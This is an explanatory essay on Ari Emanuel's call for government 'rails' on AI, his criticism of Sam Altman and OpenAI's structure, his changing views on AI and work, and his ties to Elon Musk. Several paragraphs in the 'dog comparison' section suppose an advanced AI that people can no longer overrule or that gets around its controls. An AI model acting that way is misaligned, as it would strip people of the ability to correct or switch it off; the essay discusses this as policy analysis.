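# Ari Emanuel's call for government regulation of AI

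## Who is Ari Emanuel, and what did he say about regulating AI?

Ari Emanuel is an American talent agent and entertainment executive. In June 2024, at a festival in Aspen, Colorado, he said that he saw no reason to trust the people building artificial intelligence (AI) and that the technology needed "rails" around it. He made headlines by calling Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a "con man", but his remark about government matters more for policy. AI companies in the United States largely set and enforced their own safety rules at the time, and Emanuel was saying, in a loose and offhand way, that this self-regulation wasn't good enough.

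Emanuel began his career at Creative Artists Agency, moved to InterTalent and then to International Creative Management, and left in 1995 to found the Endeavor agency with three colleagues. Endeavor merged with the much older William Morris Agency in 2009. The merged company later bought the sports agency IMG, the mixed martial arts league UFC and a 70% stake in Frieze, which runs art fairs in London, New York, Los Angeles and Seoul. It went public in 2021, and in 2023 Emanuel combined UFC with the wrestling company WWE to form TKO. He was chief executive of both Endeavor and TKO when he spoke, according to Aspen Ideas Festival's *Ariel Emanuel*. Endeavor is now called WME Group. Emanuel is its executive chairman, still runs TKO, and is the founder and principal investor of the events company MARI, according to Harry Walker Agency's *Ari Emanuel*. Many people outside the business know him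 only as the model for Ari Gold, the agent in the HBO series *Entourage*.

### OpenAI in mid-2024

Some of OpenAI's history helps explain Emanuel's complaint about Altman. The company behind ChatGPT started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Altman as a co-founder and a mission to build general-purpose AI that benefits all of humanity, as Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024) describes it. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, co-chaired the lab at the start. He left in 2018 but kept donating until September 2020, giving more than $44 million in total.

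In 2019 OpenAI adopted an unusual "capped-profit" structure. Investors could put money into a business arm and earn a limited return, while the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole. The board was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of making money if the two ever clashed. That mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) for everyone's benefit. Altman held no direct equity in the company.

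By 2024, a great deal of money was at stake in AI. ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users about two months after launching in late 2022. OpenAI had reportedly accepted $13 billion from Microsoft and was valued at $80 billion or more, according to NBC Connecticut's *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO gave him countless hours of advice on*.

The board had also tried and failed to use its power. In November 2023 the directors removed Altman as chief executive, but he was back in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had moved against him left. One of them, Helen Toner, said in May 2024 that she had acted because Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented things and sometimes lied outright, and had made it difficult for the directors to check whether safety came before profit. Around the same time Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned and accused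 Altman of breaking a promise to fund the team's research. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Altman took on a new role overseeing safety himself.

A listener at Aspen in June 2024 had some reason to wonder whether OpenAI's internal checks worked, because the chief executive had outlasted the nonprofit board, the only body inside the company with the authority to overrule him.

### The question at Aspen

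Emanuel's session, "King of the Deal", took place on Friday 28 June 2024. Tina Brown, the founding editor of The Daily Beast and that year's guest curator of the festival, interviewed him. The session description in Aspen Ideas Festival's *King of the Deal* (2024) lists leadership, deal-making and the entertainment industry's "next big bets" as topics, but doesn't mention AI. The page has no recording or transcript, so his AI remarks survive only in the passages reporters chose to quote, and their order is partly guesswork.

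AI was a secondary topic at the session. Joe Biden had done badly in a CNN debate with Donald Trump the night before, and Emanuel, a longtime Democratic donor, was furious about it. The Art Newspaper (2024) and Fox News (2024) both covered the session but wrote only about Biden.

Business Insider's *One of the most powerful men in entertainment just called OpenAI's Sam* (2024) gives the fullest account of the AI exchange. Brown asked Emanuel what he thought of AI and of the reassurances that innovators such as Altman give about it, so Brown seems to have brought up Altman first.

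Emanuel began with Musk, whom he called a friend. He said they disagree about many things but not about the risks of AI. "If he's nervous, then we should be nervous," Emanuel said, and added that he thought there should be guardrails.

Emanuel is arguing from authority, and fairly openly. He doesn't claim to understand the technology. His argument is that Musk, whom he knows and who does understand it, is worried, so the rest of us should be too. How strong this argument is depends on how far we can trust Musk's judgment. Musk helped start OpenAI and had seen the field from the inside, but he had also fallen out with Altman, sued OpenAI earlier in 2024 and built competing products. In the quoted line, Emanuel doesn't say what Musk was nervous about, although he did repeat Musk's comparison that people are to AI as dogs are to people.

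### From Altman to "these people"

Emanuel then called Altman a con man. *Hollywood tycoon Ari Emanuel blasts OpenAI’s Sam Altman after Elon Musk scared* (Hetzner, 2024), a Fortune report, has the longer version of the quotation. His reasons were that Musk had given Altman a lot of money, that OpenAI "was supposed to be a nonprofit", and that Altman was now making a lot of money. Emanuel said he didn't know why he would trust Altman, then added, "I don't know why we would trust these people."

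Fair or not, Emanuel's reasons for distrust concern only Altman and one company, but by the end of the passage he distrusts a whole group. He doesn't say who is in it. It could be the heads of the AI companies, the engineers, or Silicon Valley in general, and it is unclear whether it includes Musk, who by then had his own AI company.

To justify his "rails", Emanuel needs to show that nobody building AI can be relied on to police themselves, so somebody outside the companies has to do it. The evidence he offers only supports a case against Altman. If Altman alone were the problem, OpenAI could in principle fix it by finding another chief executive, as its board had just tried to do. A better argument would have been that every AI company faces the same conflict between safety and revenue, so Altman's character hardly matters. Emanuel doesn't make that argument in the published quotations.

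Emanuel made a broader point about how developers justify their work. He granted that people like Altman are probably very intelligent, but said he had thought about "a whole host of stuff that's bad". He replied "Really? I don't think so" to what he described as the developers' reasoning, that they had "done the calculation, and the good outweighs the bad".

He may have meant either that the harms of AI outweigh its benefits or that its developers have never properly compared the two, whatever the result would be. Business Insider wrote that he doubted innovators had properly weighed the benefits against the drawbacks, while Hetzner wrote that, in Emanuel's view, Altman had not done enough to prove that AI poses no long-term threat to society. Hetzner's version goes further than Emanuel's own words because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as a drug company has to show that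 a drug is safe before selling it.

Emanuel was probably complaining that nobody has checked whether AI does more good than harm. He went on to say that he thinks "we need AI", which he would be unlikely to say if he believed it did more harm than good. This reading also fits better with what he asked for next, since outside scrutiny can help with that check.

### Rails, and the trouble with government

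Emanuel called for regulation in modest terms. He said he didn't want to stifle innovation, but "we have to have the rails around it". He acknowledged that many people in Silicon Valley dislike government intervention, and he conceded much of their case: "it's not like the government's performed great in that area given guardrails". He finished by calling AI a "pretty dynamic technology" and saying that the limits on it would take "really long thought".

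The idea that Emanuel advocates government regulation rests entirely on those words, but in them he never quite says that the government should regulate AI. The statement that government regulation "will be necessary" is Business Insider's paraphrase, in the sentence that introduces the quotation. A summary line at the top of the same article has him saying that "the technology will be necessary", a different claim. Hetzner quotes the lines about innovation and rails but leaves out the part about government, and follows them with a question Emanuel asked about what society would be like without purpose.

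The paraphrase still looks reasonable. Emanuel raises government intervention himself, grants two objections to it, and then says "but", which most naturally implies that the government should come in anyway. It would also make little sense for him to prefer self-regulation, since he had just said he didn't trust the people who would be doing it. So it's fair to describe his remarks as a call for government regulation, though the firmest wording comes from a reporter.

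It isn't clear what Emanuel meant by "that area" in his concession about government. He might have meant regulating technology in general, with social media as the obvious example, or regulating AI in particular. Either way, he was admitting that the institution he wanted to rely on had a poor record at this kind of job, which leaves a gap in his argument. Distrust of developers is a reason to want limits they don't control, but it isn't evidence that the government can write good ones. An opponent of regulation could accept everything Emanuel said about Altman and still reply that clumsy rules would hold back a technology he says we need without making it much safer.

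He could have answered that mediocre rules may still be better than leaving the decision to people who profit from it, since rules can be amended and voters can remove the politicians who write them. He didn't give that answer in any published quotation. The closest he came was his appeal to "really long thought", which could mean that the government would do better this time if it took more care. But he also called the technology "dynamic", and the longer the government takes to think, the more likely its rules are to be out of date.

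Emanuel's low opinion of government went beyond politeness to Silicon Valley. In the same session, he offered a test for the presidency, asking whether you would want Biden or Trump to drive from Beverly Hills to Malibu at night. If the answer was neither, he said, then neither could run what he called a $27 trillion company. He thought badly of both of the people likely to lead the government for the next four years, but he still wanted it to put limits on AI. That probably makes his call a little more persuasive, since it can't be put down to a general faith in regulators. It also makes it stranger that he said so little about how the government should regulate AI.

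Emanuel's reported remarks contain almost no detail about the regulation he wanted. He named no agency to take charge and no existing or proposed law that he supported. He described no test that a model would have to pass and no penalty for a company that broke the rules. It is unclear whether he wanted the government to approve AI systems before their release or punish companies after something went wrong, or whether he wanted rules for every developer or just the largest. The word "rails" could cover any of these. He may have said more on stage, but it is at least as likely that he had no particular scheme in mind. He was answering an interviewer's question in a session about the entertainment business.

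### What Altman had said two days earlier

Altman had spoken at the same festival on Wednesday 26 June, when the NBC News anchor Lester Holt interviewed him and his close friend Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. The Aspen Institute (2024) billed that afternoon's programme as the high point of the festival.

Part of what Altman said there is close to what Emanuel said on the Friday. "We need to learn how to make safe technology," Altman told Holt, according to Business Insider's *AI companies need to get society's input as they build out the* (2024). He added that building safe products includes "an ongoing dialogue with society". Taken literally, Altman's words mean that developers don't yet know how to make AI safe and shouldn't work it out alone, and Emanuel would presumably have agreed with both points.

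The two approaches differ over who gets to decide. In a dialogue, a company can listen carefully and still do what it had planned. Rails would prevent that or penalize the company for trying. In his reported remarks from Aspen, Altman didn't say what would happen if society's feedback were "stop", which is when the two approaches would diverge.

Chesky, who was there to support Altman, came closer to addressing trust. He said that people shouldn't be left thinking "there's only a few people controlling the future". He also argued that the technology ultimately matters less than the people who build with it, their values, and whether they are good people. Emanuel applied roughly the same standard two days later and reached the opposite conclusion. If the outcome depends on the character of a few executives, someone who thinks one of them is a con man has good reason to want a safeguard that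 doesn't depend on character.

Hetzner points out that Altman himself had argued a year earlier that people should not trust any single AI company or chief executive without evidence that the trust is deserved. Altman and Emanuel therefore held similar views on the principle, though they would have disagreed about whether Altman had supplied the evidence.

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Business Insider asked for comment on Emanuel's remarks, and it did not respond to Fortune either. Emanuel later backed Musk's $97.4 billion bid to buy OpenAI and called Altman a "phony", as reported in TheWrap's *Ari Emanuel Slams Sam Altman as ‘Phony’ for ‘Cheating’ OpenAI’s Original Mission*.

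## Which dangers does he see, and how has his view changed?

Emanuel sounded much more relaxed about AI when he talked about it in public a year before Aspen, and he has returned to the subject several times since. He has hardly changed his basic prediction that AI will do a lot of the work people do now and leave them with more free time. That prospect worried him at Aspen, but by the autumn of 2025 he was describing it as an opportunity.

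### 2023: a useful tool

Freakonomics Radio (2023) published host Stephen Dubner's interview with Emanuel on 31 May as episode 544. They had recorded it before Hollywood's writers went on strike early that month, so Emanuel's comments about AI and writing weren't a response to the strike. He expected AI to become "a very important development tool", according to Deadline's *Endeavor CEO Ari Emanuel* (2023). In Hollywood, development usually means turning an idea into a filmable script. Emanuel didn't think AI could create the way the writer and director James L. Brooks can, but he thought Brooks might find it helpful.

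Emanuel saw a danger to creative work. He asked himself whether there were "protections we have to put in place for music, in books, writing" and answered that there were, then played the point down as "just change and normal". He didn't say what the protections should be or whether they should come from, for example, a union contract, a court ruling on copyright or a new law. His worry here was narrower than the one he voiced at Aspen. A rule against training AI on novels without permission would protect novelists, but it wouldn't address an AI system that its own developers can't control.

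His main reason for calm came from his son Leo, a computer science student at Michigan. Emanuel had told Leo that programming would go away. Leo replied that in chess, two computers playing each other draw, but a human and a computer playing together beat a computer alone. If the same is true of other work, AI makes people more valuable instead of replacing them.

Leo's example once had good support. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, began promoting chess between human-computer teams in 1998. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs then still made strategic mistakes that a careful person could catch. They have since become far stronger than any human player, so a human partner has much less to correct. Correspondence chess gives a rough test, because its main international federation lets players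 consult programs and take days over a move. Top players there now draw nearly all their games. If the human partners still added much, the better ones would presumably win more often. "Computer-human win" therefore looks out of date, although a team shouldn't do worse than the program alone, since the human can always play the program's moves.

The chess example may be more worrying than reassuring, because people and machines together were the best players for a while, and then the human contribution shrank. Film-making might be different, because a script has no correct answer and audiences may care who wrote it. Chess offers some support for the point about audiences, since fans still follow games between humans even though a phone could beat both players.

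Emanuel also cited the technology writer George Gilder, who he said would argue that "technology has only added to employment". He has long trusted Gilder. Mind Matters' *At COSM 2025* (2025) describes how Emanuel read Gilder's *Life After Television* in the 1990s, called him and became his friend. In All-In Podcast's *Ari Emanuel on the Future of Entertainment*, a conversation from September 2025, he still credited Gilder with the idea that shaped his company, which was that unlimited distribution would make content more valuable.

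Being right about television doesn't make Gilder right about jobs, though. Over the last two centuries, his claim has been roughly true of total employment but false of many particular trades, which disappeared. It held for total employment because when machines took over some tasks, people moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI can do most of those too, people will have fewer tasks to move to. Horses are a standard counterexample. Early industry gave them more work for decades, but then engines that could do nearly everything a horse did made most working horses redundant. Emanuel seems to have noticed that Gilder's view was open to dispute, because he immediately added, "Elon would say something else."

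### The dog comparison

Musk's view was much darker. Emanuel told Dubner that Musk had once asked him whether he had dogs. When Emanuel said he had four, Musk told him that he would be to AI what his dogs were to him: "You're the dog." Emanuel said the exchange was very funny and had made him nervous. Dubner objected that dogs have a great life. "I guess," Emanuel said, and concluded that people would have "a lot more free time" and that the experience economy (businesses that sell things to do rather than things to own) would become very important.

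At Aspen he told almost the same story but ended it differently. In Hetzner's account, Emanuel introduced Musk's remark with "this scared me" and followed it with "I don't want to be a dog." He said nothing about free time in the quoted passage.

This is only thin evidence that he had grown more frightened in the intervening year, because he was nervous in both tellings and the interviewers steered him in different directions. Dubner offered a cheerful interpretation, which Emanuel half accepted, while Brown asked about the reassurances that people like Altman give. His response to his nerves changed more clearly, from moving on to business in 2023 to asking for guardrails in 2024.

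Musk's comparison expresses a fear of losing control. A pet dog can have a very comfortable life, but its owner decides where it lives, what it eats, whether it breeds and when a vet puts it down. The dog can't check the reasons for these decisions or overrule them. If people stood in that relation to AI, they would no longer decide their own future or be the ones whose judgment counts. Dubner's objection doesn't really deal with this, because he was talking about how well dogs live, and even a kind owner makes these decisions for the dog.

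Hetzner links the remark to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and to the fear of experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that Silicon Valley won't stop at AGI. Hetzner adds that a superintelligence could become self-aware and leave humans as the second most advanced species on Earth. But the fear doesn't depend on self-awareness. A chess program beats every human player without, as far as anyone knows, being aware of anything. A system that ran power grids or armies much better than people can might be very hard to overrule, whether or not it was self-aware.

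The comparison assumes, without arguing for it, that AI will surpass people by about as much as people surpass dogs, and that whoever is more intelligent ends up in charge. But dogs didn't design their owners, whereas people are building AI and, at least for now, can decide how to train it, what to let it do and whether to switch it off. If those controls keep working, Musk's picture is wrong. A pessimist would reply that a capable enough system could get around them, but Emanuel didn't make that case in either telling. The comparison may also be too optimistic, since people treat many other animals far worse than dogs. Thousands of years of breeding have made dogs and people fond of each other, and nothing guarantees the same fondness between AI and people.

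Emanuel's attack on Altman and his dog comparison also describe different dangers, which he raised in the same answer at Aspen without separating them. The first is a dishonest executive who cuts corners on safety. Audits, disclosure rules or a more honest executive could help with that. The second is a system that nobody can control, and an honest executive could lose control of it too. Rules against this second danger would have to limit how capable a system companies may build, or make them prove that they can contain it.

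### A society without purpose

At Aspen, Emanuel also asked what society would be like "in that world when there's no purpose", a worry that has less to do with who is in charge. It's unclear from the published quotation which world he meant. Given his earlier forecast, it was probably one where AI does most of the work, but one where people are kept like pets would also fit.

The question is based on the assumption that people get much of their purpose from work. Many do, because a job gives them a routine, colleagues and some evidence that other people need them. But plenty of people have full lives after they retire, and many with jobs find them pointless. The worry is more serious if AI also takes over useful things people do outside paid work, such as caring for a sick relative or coaching a team, which feel worthwhile partly because somebody has to do them.

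Even perfectly safe AI could leave people without purpose, and the usual safety rules wouldn't prevent that. Tests before release can show whether a model gives dangerous instructions or disobeys its operators, but not whether people will still feel that they matter in a society that relies on it. A government might have to slow automation itself to prevent this loss of purpose, but Emanuel had just said that he didn't want to stifle innovation.

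### The three-day week

By the autumn of 2025 he was talking about the same future much more happily. "There's going to be more free time," he told the Financial Times (Fore, 2025, *Like Bill Gates, this sports billionaire says a 3-day work week is*). Emanuel thought the working week could realistically fall to four or even three days in the coming years. He said that humans are social animals who "can't just sit at home" and would go to concerts, sport and his own live events, in which he has invested a good deal of money.

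Live events relieve boredom better than they make up for a lack of purpose. A fight or a concert gives people a good evening and something to talk about, but nobody in the crowd is needed the way a nurse or an electrician is.

Emanuel's evidence for the shorter week is weak. On the All-In Podcast he argued that Americans already work about four days a week, citing the fact that they do much of their driving between eleven and four and that hotels take many more bookings for Thursdays. That November, on the investing podcast Invest Like the Best, he added that the Netherlands had moved to a four-day week and suggested that by 2027 the weekend might start on Wednesday. Remote and flexible work since the pandemic would explain the traffic and the hotel bookings just as well, and someone who runs errands at noon may be answering emails at ten at night. The Dutch have had short average working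 weeks for decades, largely because so many work part-time.

He had also been to see Musk's robots that week, and on the All-In Podcast he repeated Musk's figures that about 100 million people in the United States do the work and each robot can replace five of them. (Total US employment is above 160 million, so Musk may have meant only some kinds of work.) Emanuel thought Musk could build a million robots, which would replace five million workers, or 5% of Musk's total. Cutting everyone from five days to three without losing output means replacing 40% of the work, which would take eight million robots. A million robots wouldn't be enough on their own, though a three-day week may still be possible because software would presumably do some of the work.

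Emanuel spoke of a three-day week with full employment, but he didn't explain why robots would lead to shorter weeks instead of fewer jobs. An employer who buys a robot that can replace five workers has an obvious reason to dismiss them, and much less reason to keep them all on for three days a week at full pay. In the past, shorter hours came partly from union pressure and partly from law, including the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which helped establish the 40-hour week in the United States. A three-day week with full employment may well need government action too. That would have been a good argument for regulation, but Emanuel didn't make it in either interview.

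Other executives have made similar forecasts. Fore quotes Bill Gates wondering about a two- or three-day week and Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, predicting three and a half days for the next generation. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in 2025 that AI could "probably" bring a four-day week, but he doubted that companies would run out of work, because higher productivity lets them pursue more of their ideas. History gives his doubt some support, since American workers produce several times as much per hour as they did in the 1940s and a full-time job still takes about 40 hours a week.

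When a host of the All-In Podcast asked Emanuel how much time he spent thinking about AI tools, he said he didn't know enough about AI and wasn't smart enough to. He was explaining why he preferred to invest in live events, so this is weak evidence that he had retreated from what he said at Aspen. He was still taking his cue from Musk, who had shown him some robots that impressed him and left him expecting a three-day working week.

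### Phones, and a comparison he hasn't made

Emanuel's most critical remark about an earlier technology also comes from his November 2025 interview. He said that phones detach people from one another, which makes them want places where they can enjoy something together. He thinks phones also help sell tickets, since people like to show everyone what a good time they are having. The episode description for Invest Like the Best calls his strategy an "anti-AI bet" because he expects live and physical experiences to become more valuable as AI makes digital content cheaper.

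If phones have pulled people apart, they are a fairly good precedent for regulating AI early, because nearly everyone had one before anybody understood the effects. Emanuel drew a commercial lesson from phones instead. According to Hetzner, Twitter founder Jack Dorsey has made a similar comparison as a warning, saying that the damage his engagement-driven algorithms did to human behaviour could look small next to the damage from AI.

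In his reported remarks, Emanuel compares AI with things from work and leisure, not with heavily regulated technologies such as nuclear power, medicines or aviation. Musk's dog analogy doesn't point to any particular law either. A comparison with a regulated technology would have made Emanuel's position much clearer. For example, someone who compares AI to nuclear power is probably thinking of licences and inspections before anyone turns the system on, while someone who compares it to cars may have safety standards, recalls and lawsuits in mind.

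### The memoir tour

Emanuel published his memoir, *Roll the Calls*, in September 2026 and gave a series of interviews to promote it. Powell (2026), in *TKO head Ari Emanuel on why he deals with people regardless of*, noted on 22 September that Emanuel had shared his thoughts on AI. In an interview about the memoir, New York magazine described him as "betting on a post-work utopia". The phrase is the magazine's, and "betting" may refer more to his investments than to his hopes. Still, a post-work world goes well beyond a three-day week, and it sounds a lot like the world without purpose that had troubled him two years earlier.

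It is unclear whether he still wants the government to regulate AI. He spoke with the television host Rachel Maddow on the day the book came out, and Sprung (2026), in *Ari Emanuel On Relationships With Trump, Musk, White, Ellison, UFC, Saudis*, reports his remarks on Trump, Saudi Arabia and media mergers but none on AI. WNYC's *Ari Emanuel on Donald Trump, Elon Musk, and Mixing Business with Politics*, a summary of his interview with David Remnick of The New Yorker, does not list AI among the topics either. These two long conversations with political journalists were a good chance to press the case for regulation. If he had done so at any length, the write-ups would probably have included it, though a brief mention may have gone unreported.

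## Does his argument hold, given his own interests?

Emanuel didn't lay out his case for regulation step by step, but his remarks at Aspen and during a 2025 fight over OpenAI add up to roughly this argument:

1. The people building AI make money from it.
2. OpenAI promised to be a nonprofit and went back on its promise.
3. So its leaders' assurances about safety deserve little trust.
4. So somebody outside the companies has to set limits.

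Emanuel's conclusion is reasonable, but he got some facts about Altman and OpenAI wrong, and there is a better argument for it that doesn't depend on Altman. Emanuel is also a friend and business partner of Altman's main rival, which is a good reason to check what he says about OpenAI.

### Was Altman making a lot of money?

Altman was making little directly from OpenAI. He held no direct equity when Emanuel spoke, and the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show pay of about $65,000 for him in 2023, plus about $11,000 in other compensation. Bloomberg put his fortune at $2 billion, according to Hetzner, but most of it came from his other investments.

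Altman still had no direct equity in OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Vanity Fair he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup incubator he once ran. He called having no equity a "big trust-destroying thing" and now regrets turning down the stock, because people found the refusal suspicious.

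Altman's other holdings are a more serious problem. OpenAI has confidentially filed to go public. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of possible conflicts with Altman's large personal portfolio. If OpenAI buys from a company that Altman partly owns, he can profit from the deal even if he owns no OpenAI shares.

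Ambition, like money, can bias someone. When Vanity Fair asked Altman whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true", and that he wanted to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark. Someone who hopes to leave a mark by building AGI has a strong motive to play down evidence that building it is dangerous. So Emanuel was probably wrong about the money but right that Altman had a personal stake in going ahead.

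### Did OpenAI break its promise?

When Emanuel complained that OpenAI "was supposed to be a nonprofit", a nonprofit still legally controlled it. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which Altman signed, describes the charity as the governing body for all of OpenAI and gives the charity's mission as building AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That mission is hard to reconcile with a business that sold subscriptions and had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft.

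In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to go further, with a plan for the charity to give up control of the business and fund work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI dropped the proposal to end the charity's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In October 2025, it removed the limits on investors' profits and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to balance a stated public mission against its shareholders' returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

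OpenAI's business converted to a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit still sits above it. Some press coverage blurs this, such as Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, which describes OpenAI as converting from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation. Altman says the nonprofit will stay above the business if OpenAI goes public, and that the mission will take priority if it ever conflicts with returns.

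Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what it promised. If the promise was that nobody would get rich from OpenAI, the company broke it in 2019, when it first let investors earn a return. OpenAI has kept its promise on paper if it promised only that a nonprofit would have final control. But the nonprofit's directors failed when they last tried to overrule Altman, in November 2023.

### Does Altman deserve trust?

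The best evidence supporting Emanuel's distrust of Altman is what Toner and Leike said after working with him. Toner saw Altman's conduct firsthand, though she was also defending a decision that had led to her losing her seat on the board.

Some evidence supports the other side. The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's firing for OpenAI's new board and concluded in March 2024 that his conduct hadn't required his removal. It blamed a breakdown in trust and found that the old board hadn't acted out of concern about product safety. But OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't judge how well the evidence supports these findings.

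Emanuel didn't need to prove that Altman is a con man to argue for outside oversight. Altman himself had said that trust in an AI company should depend on evidence, and Toner's main complaint was that the directors couldn't get that evidence because they depended on Altman for their information. If both are right, outsiders need a source of information about AI companies that the chief executives don't control, which is most of an argument for oversight.

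### A better argument for regulation

The stronger case rests on the conflict between safety and revenue, which every AI company faces even if its leaders are honest.

Suppose a company expects to earn $1 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of doing $200 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the release does society more harm than good unless customers benefit greatly from the model. But if the company is worth $50 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million, less than it expects to earn. An executive who considers only the company's finances will therefore release the model, and won't have to lie to anyone to do it.

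Competition makes this worse. A cautious executive who delays a release may lose customers to a rival with a similar model without much reducing the risk to the public. Each company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have a reason not to go first. A rule that binds all of them would help.

An opponent could accept all this and still prefer another remedy, such as a requirement that AI companies carry insurance, which would leave insurers to judge the risks. But this is still a limit set from outside, and it takes a law to make every company buy the insurance. Ordinary lawsuits don't need a new law, but they work badly when the damage is more than a company can pay for.

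OpenAI's restructuring is a little evidence that outsiders with legal power can influence an AI company. The original plan would have ended the charity's control of OpenAI, but the charity kept control after two attorneys general got involved. They were enforcing charity law, however, and most AI companies have no controlling charity for an attorney general to protect.

### The $97.4 billion bid

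In February 2025 Emanuel, who had criticised OpenAI, joined a $97.4 billion offer led by Musk to buy it. He took part through his investment firm, Emanuel Capital Management. Fortune (2025) lists several other investors, along with Musk's AI company, xAI, which could have merged with OpenAI after the deal.

Emanuel defended the bid in remarks that TheWrap published. He said the group wanted to buy the charity's majority share of the business, "call it 51%", not the charity itself, and that the charity would receive the $97.4 billion. He objected that Altman would be "on both sides of the negotiating table" under OpenAI's own plan, and accused him of being "phony" and trying to cheat the charity.

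It's unclear how Emanuel delivered these remarks. TheWrap places them at a live Freakonomics Radio show on Thursday 13 February, but Freakonomics later called the event "The Show That Never Happened". The passage reads like a prepared statement, with the charity's legal name and revenue figures to the dollar, so he may have given it to reporters in writing. TheWrap appears to be the only source for the wording.

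He also said OpenAI's business took in $200 million in 2022 and $1.6 billion in 2023, while the charity got almost nothing. The charity's tax filings support his claim about the charity, but his figures for the business are wrong.

| | Emanuel's figure | Filings and press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Charity's income, 2022 | $44,485 | $44,485 |
| Charity's income, 2023 | $5 million | $5.36 million |
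| Business revenue, 2022 | $200 million | About $28 million |
| Business revenue, 2023 | $1.6 billion | Probably under $1.2 billion |

The $200 million was a forecast for 2023, not 2022, that OpenAI had given investors, according to Dastin, Hu and Dave (2022). Actual revenue in 2022 was reportedly $28 million, with a loss of $540 million (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The $1.6 billion was an annualized rate, calculated by projecting OpenAI's recent sales at the end of 2023 over a full year. That rate had only passed $1 billion in August. If sales rose steadily, total revenue for 2023 can't have been much more than $1.2 billion.

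Both mistakes make the charity look worse treated than it was. But the correct figures are also lopsided, and in one respect Emanuel's case was stronger than he made it. Nearly all of the charity's $44,485 in 2022 was investment income, and only $1,611 came from contributions. Contributions rose to about $5 million in 2023, but charities don't generally have to name their donors publicly, so the money may not have come from the business.

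The bigger problem is that a charity's yearly income is weak evidence of whether anyone is cheating it. OpenAI's business was losing money, so it had no profits to hand over. The charity owned control of the business and a claim on its future profits, and the important question was how much those were worth.

If 51% of the business was worth $97.4 billion, as Emanuel's numbers imply, all of it was worth about $191 billion. Weeks later, investors agreed to put in money at a valuation of $300 billion, which would make a 51% share worth $153 billion. The 51% was a loose guess, so the comparison is rough, but the offer doesn't look generous. In October 2025 the charity received a 26% stake then worth about $130 billion, more than Musk had offered, and it kept control. The bid may have helped the charity get these terms, since the board would have found it awkward to let the charity's interest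 go for less than a buyer had publicly offered.

Altman's reply was mostly about Musk. He turned the offer down on Musk's platform X and jokingly offered to buy it for $9.74 billion. He then told Bloomberg that Musk acted from a "position of insecurity" and that he wished Musk "would just compete by creating a better product". OpenAI's board rejected the bid that Friday. Altman's remarks don't answer Emanuel's point about who was setting the price, though they may be fair comment on a rival. Emanuel was right that a chief executive shouldn't negotiate for both a charity and the business that wants to buy its rights.

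### What the 2026 trial settled

Musk was also suing OpenAI for more than $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of its restructuring, according to Jones (2026), in *OpenAI goes after Ari Emanuel’s WME in Musk legal drama*. He argued that the company had defrauded him as a donor by moving away from its nonprofit roots. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

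Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. After a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously decided in less than two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (WNYC, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The time limit was three years, and he had sued in 2024, four years after his last contribution. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

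The verdict doesn't settle whether Emanuel was right about OpenAI. The jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It also didn't rule on Altman's honesty, although hours of testimony dealt with his integrity (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*).

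The trial does show how little a private lawsuit can do to check an AI company. Musk sued over his donations to OpenAI and lost because he filed too late. The case was about money and promises, so even if he had won, the court would have had no reason to examine whether OpenAI's models were safe. Emanuel could have used this as an argument for regulation.

### Emanuel's own interests

Emanuel's closest tie is to Musk, who briefly sat on Endeavor's board and has been his guest in Greece. Emanuel also played a part in Musk's takeover of Twitter, according to Jones. By April 2026 WME, his talent agency, was sending press releases for Musk's lawyer in the OpenAI case, and OpenAI's lawyers had told the agency to preserve its communications about the company. A source close to WME told Jones that "Ari is team Elon".

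This tie would incline Emanuel to think badly of Altman and to favour any measure that slowed OpenAI down. It probably matters most for the "con man" remark. It matters less for his call for regulation, because a general law would cover Musk's company too.

His talent business gives him a different reason to want limits. An agency earns a commission on what its clients are paid, so it loses money if studios use AI instead of actors and writers. Hetzner notes that products such as OpenAI's video generator Sora could hurt Emanuel's business. But fairly narrow rules on copyright and digital replicas (AI-made copies of a real person's face, voice or performance) would protect that income. His business interest gives him no particular reason to worry about people becoming like dogs to a superior AI.

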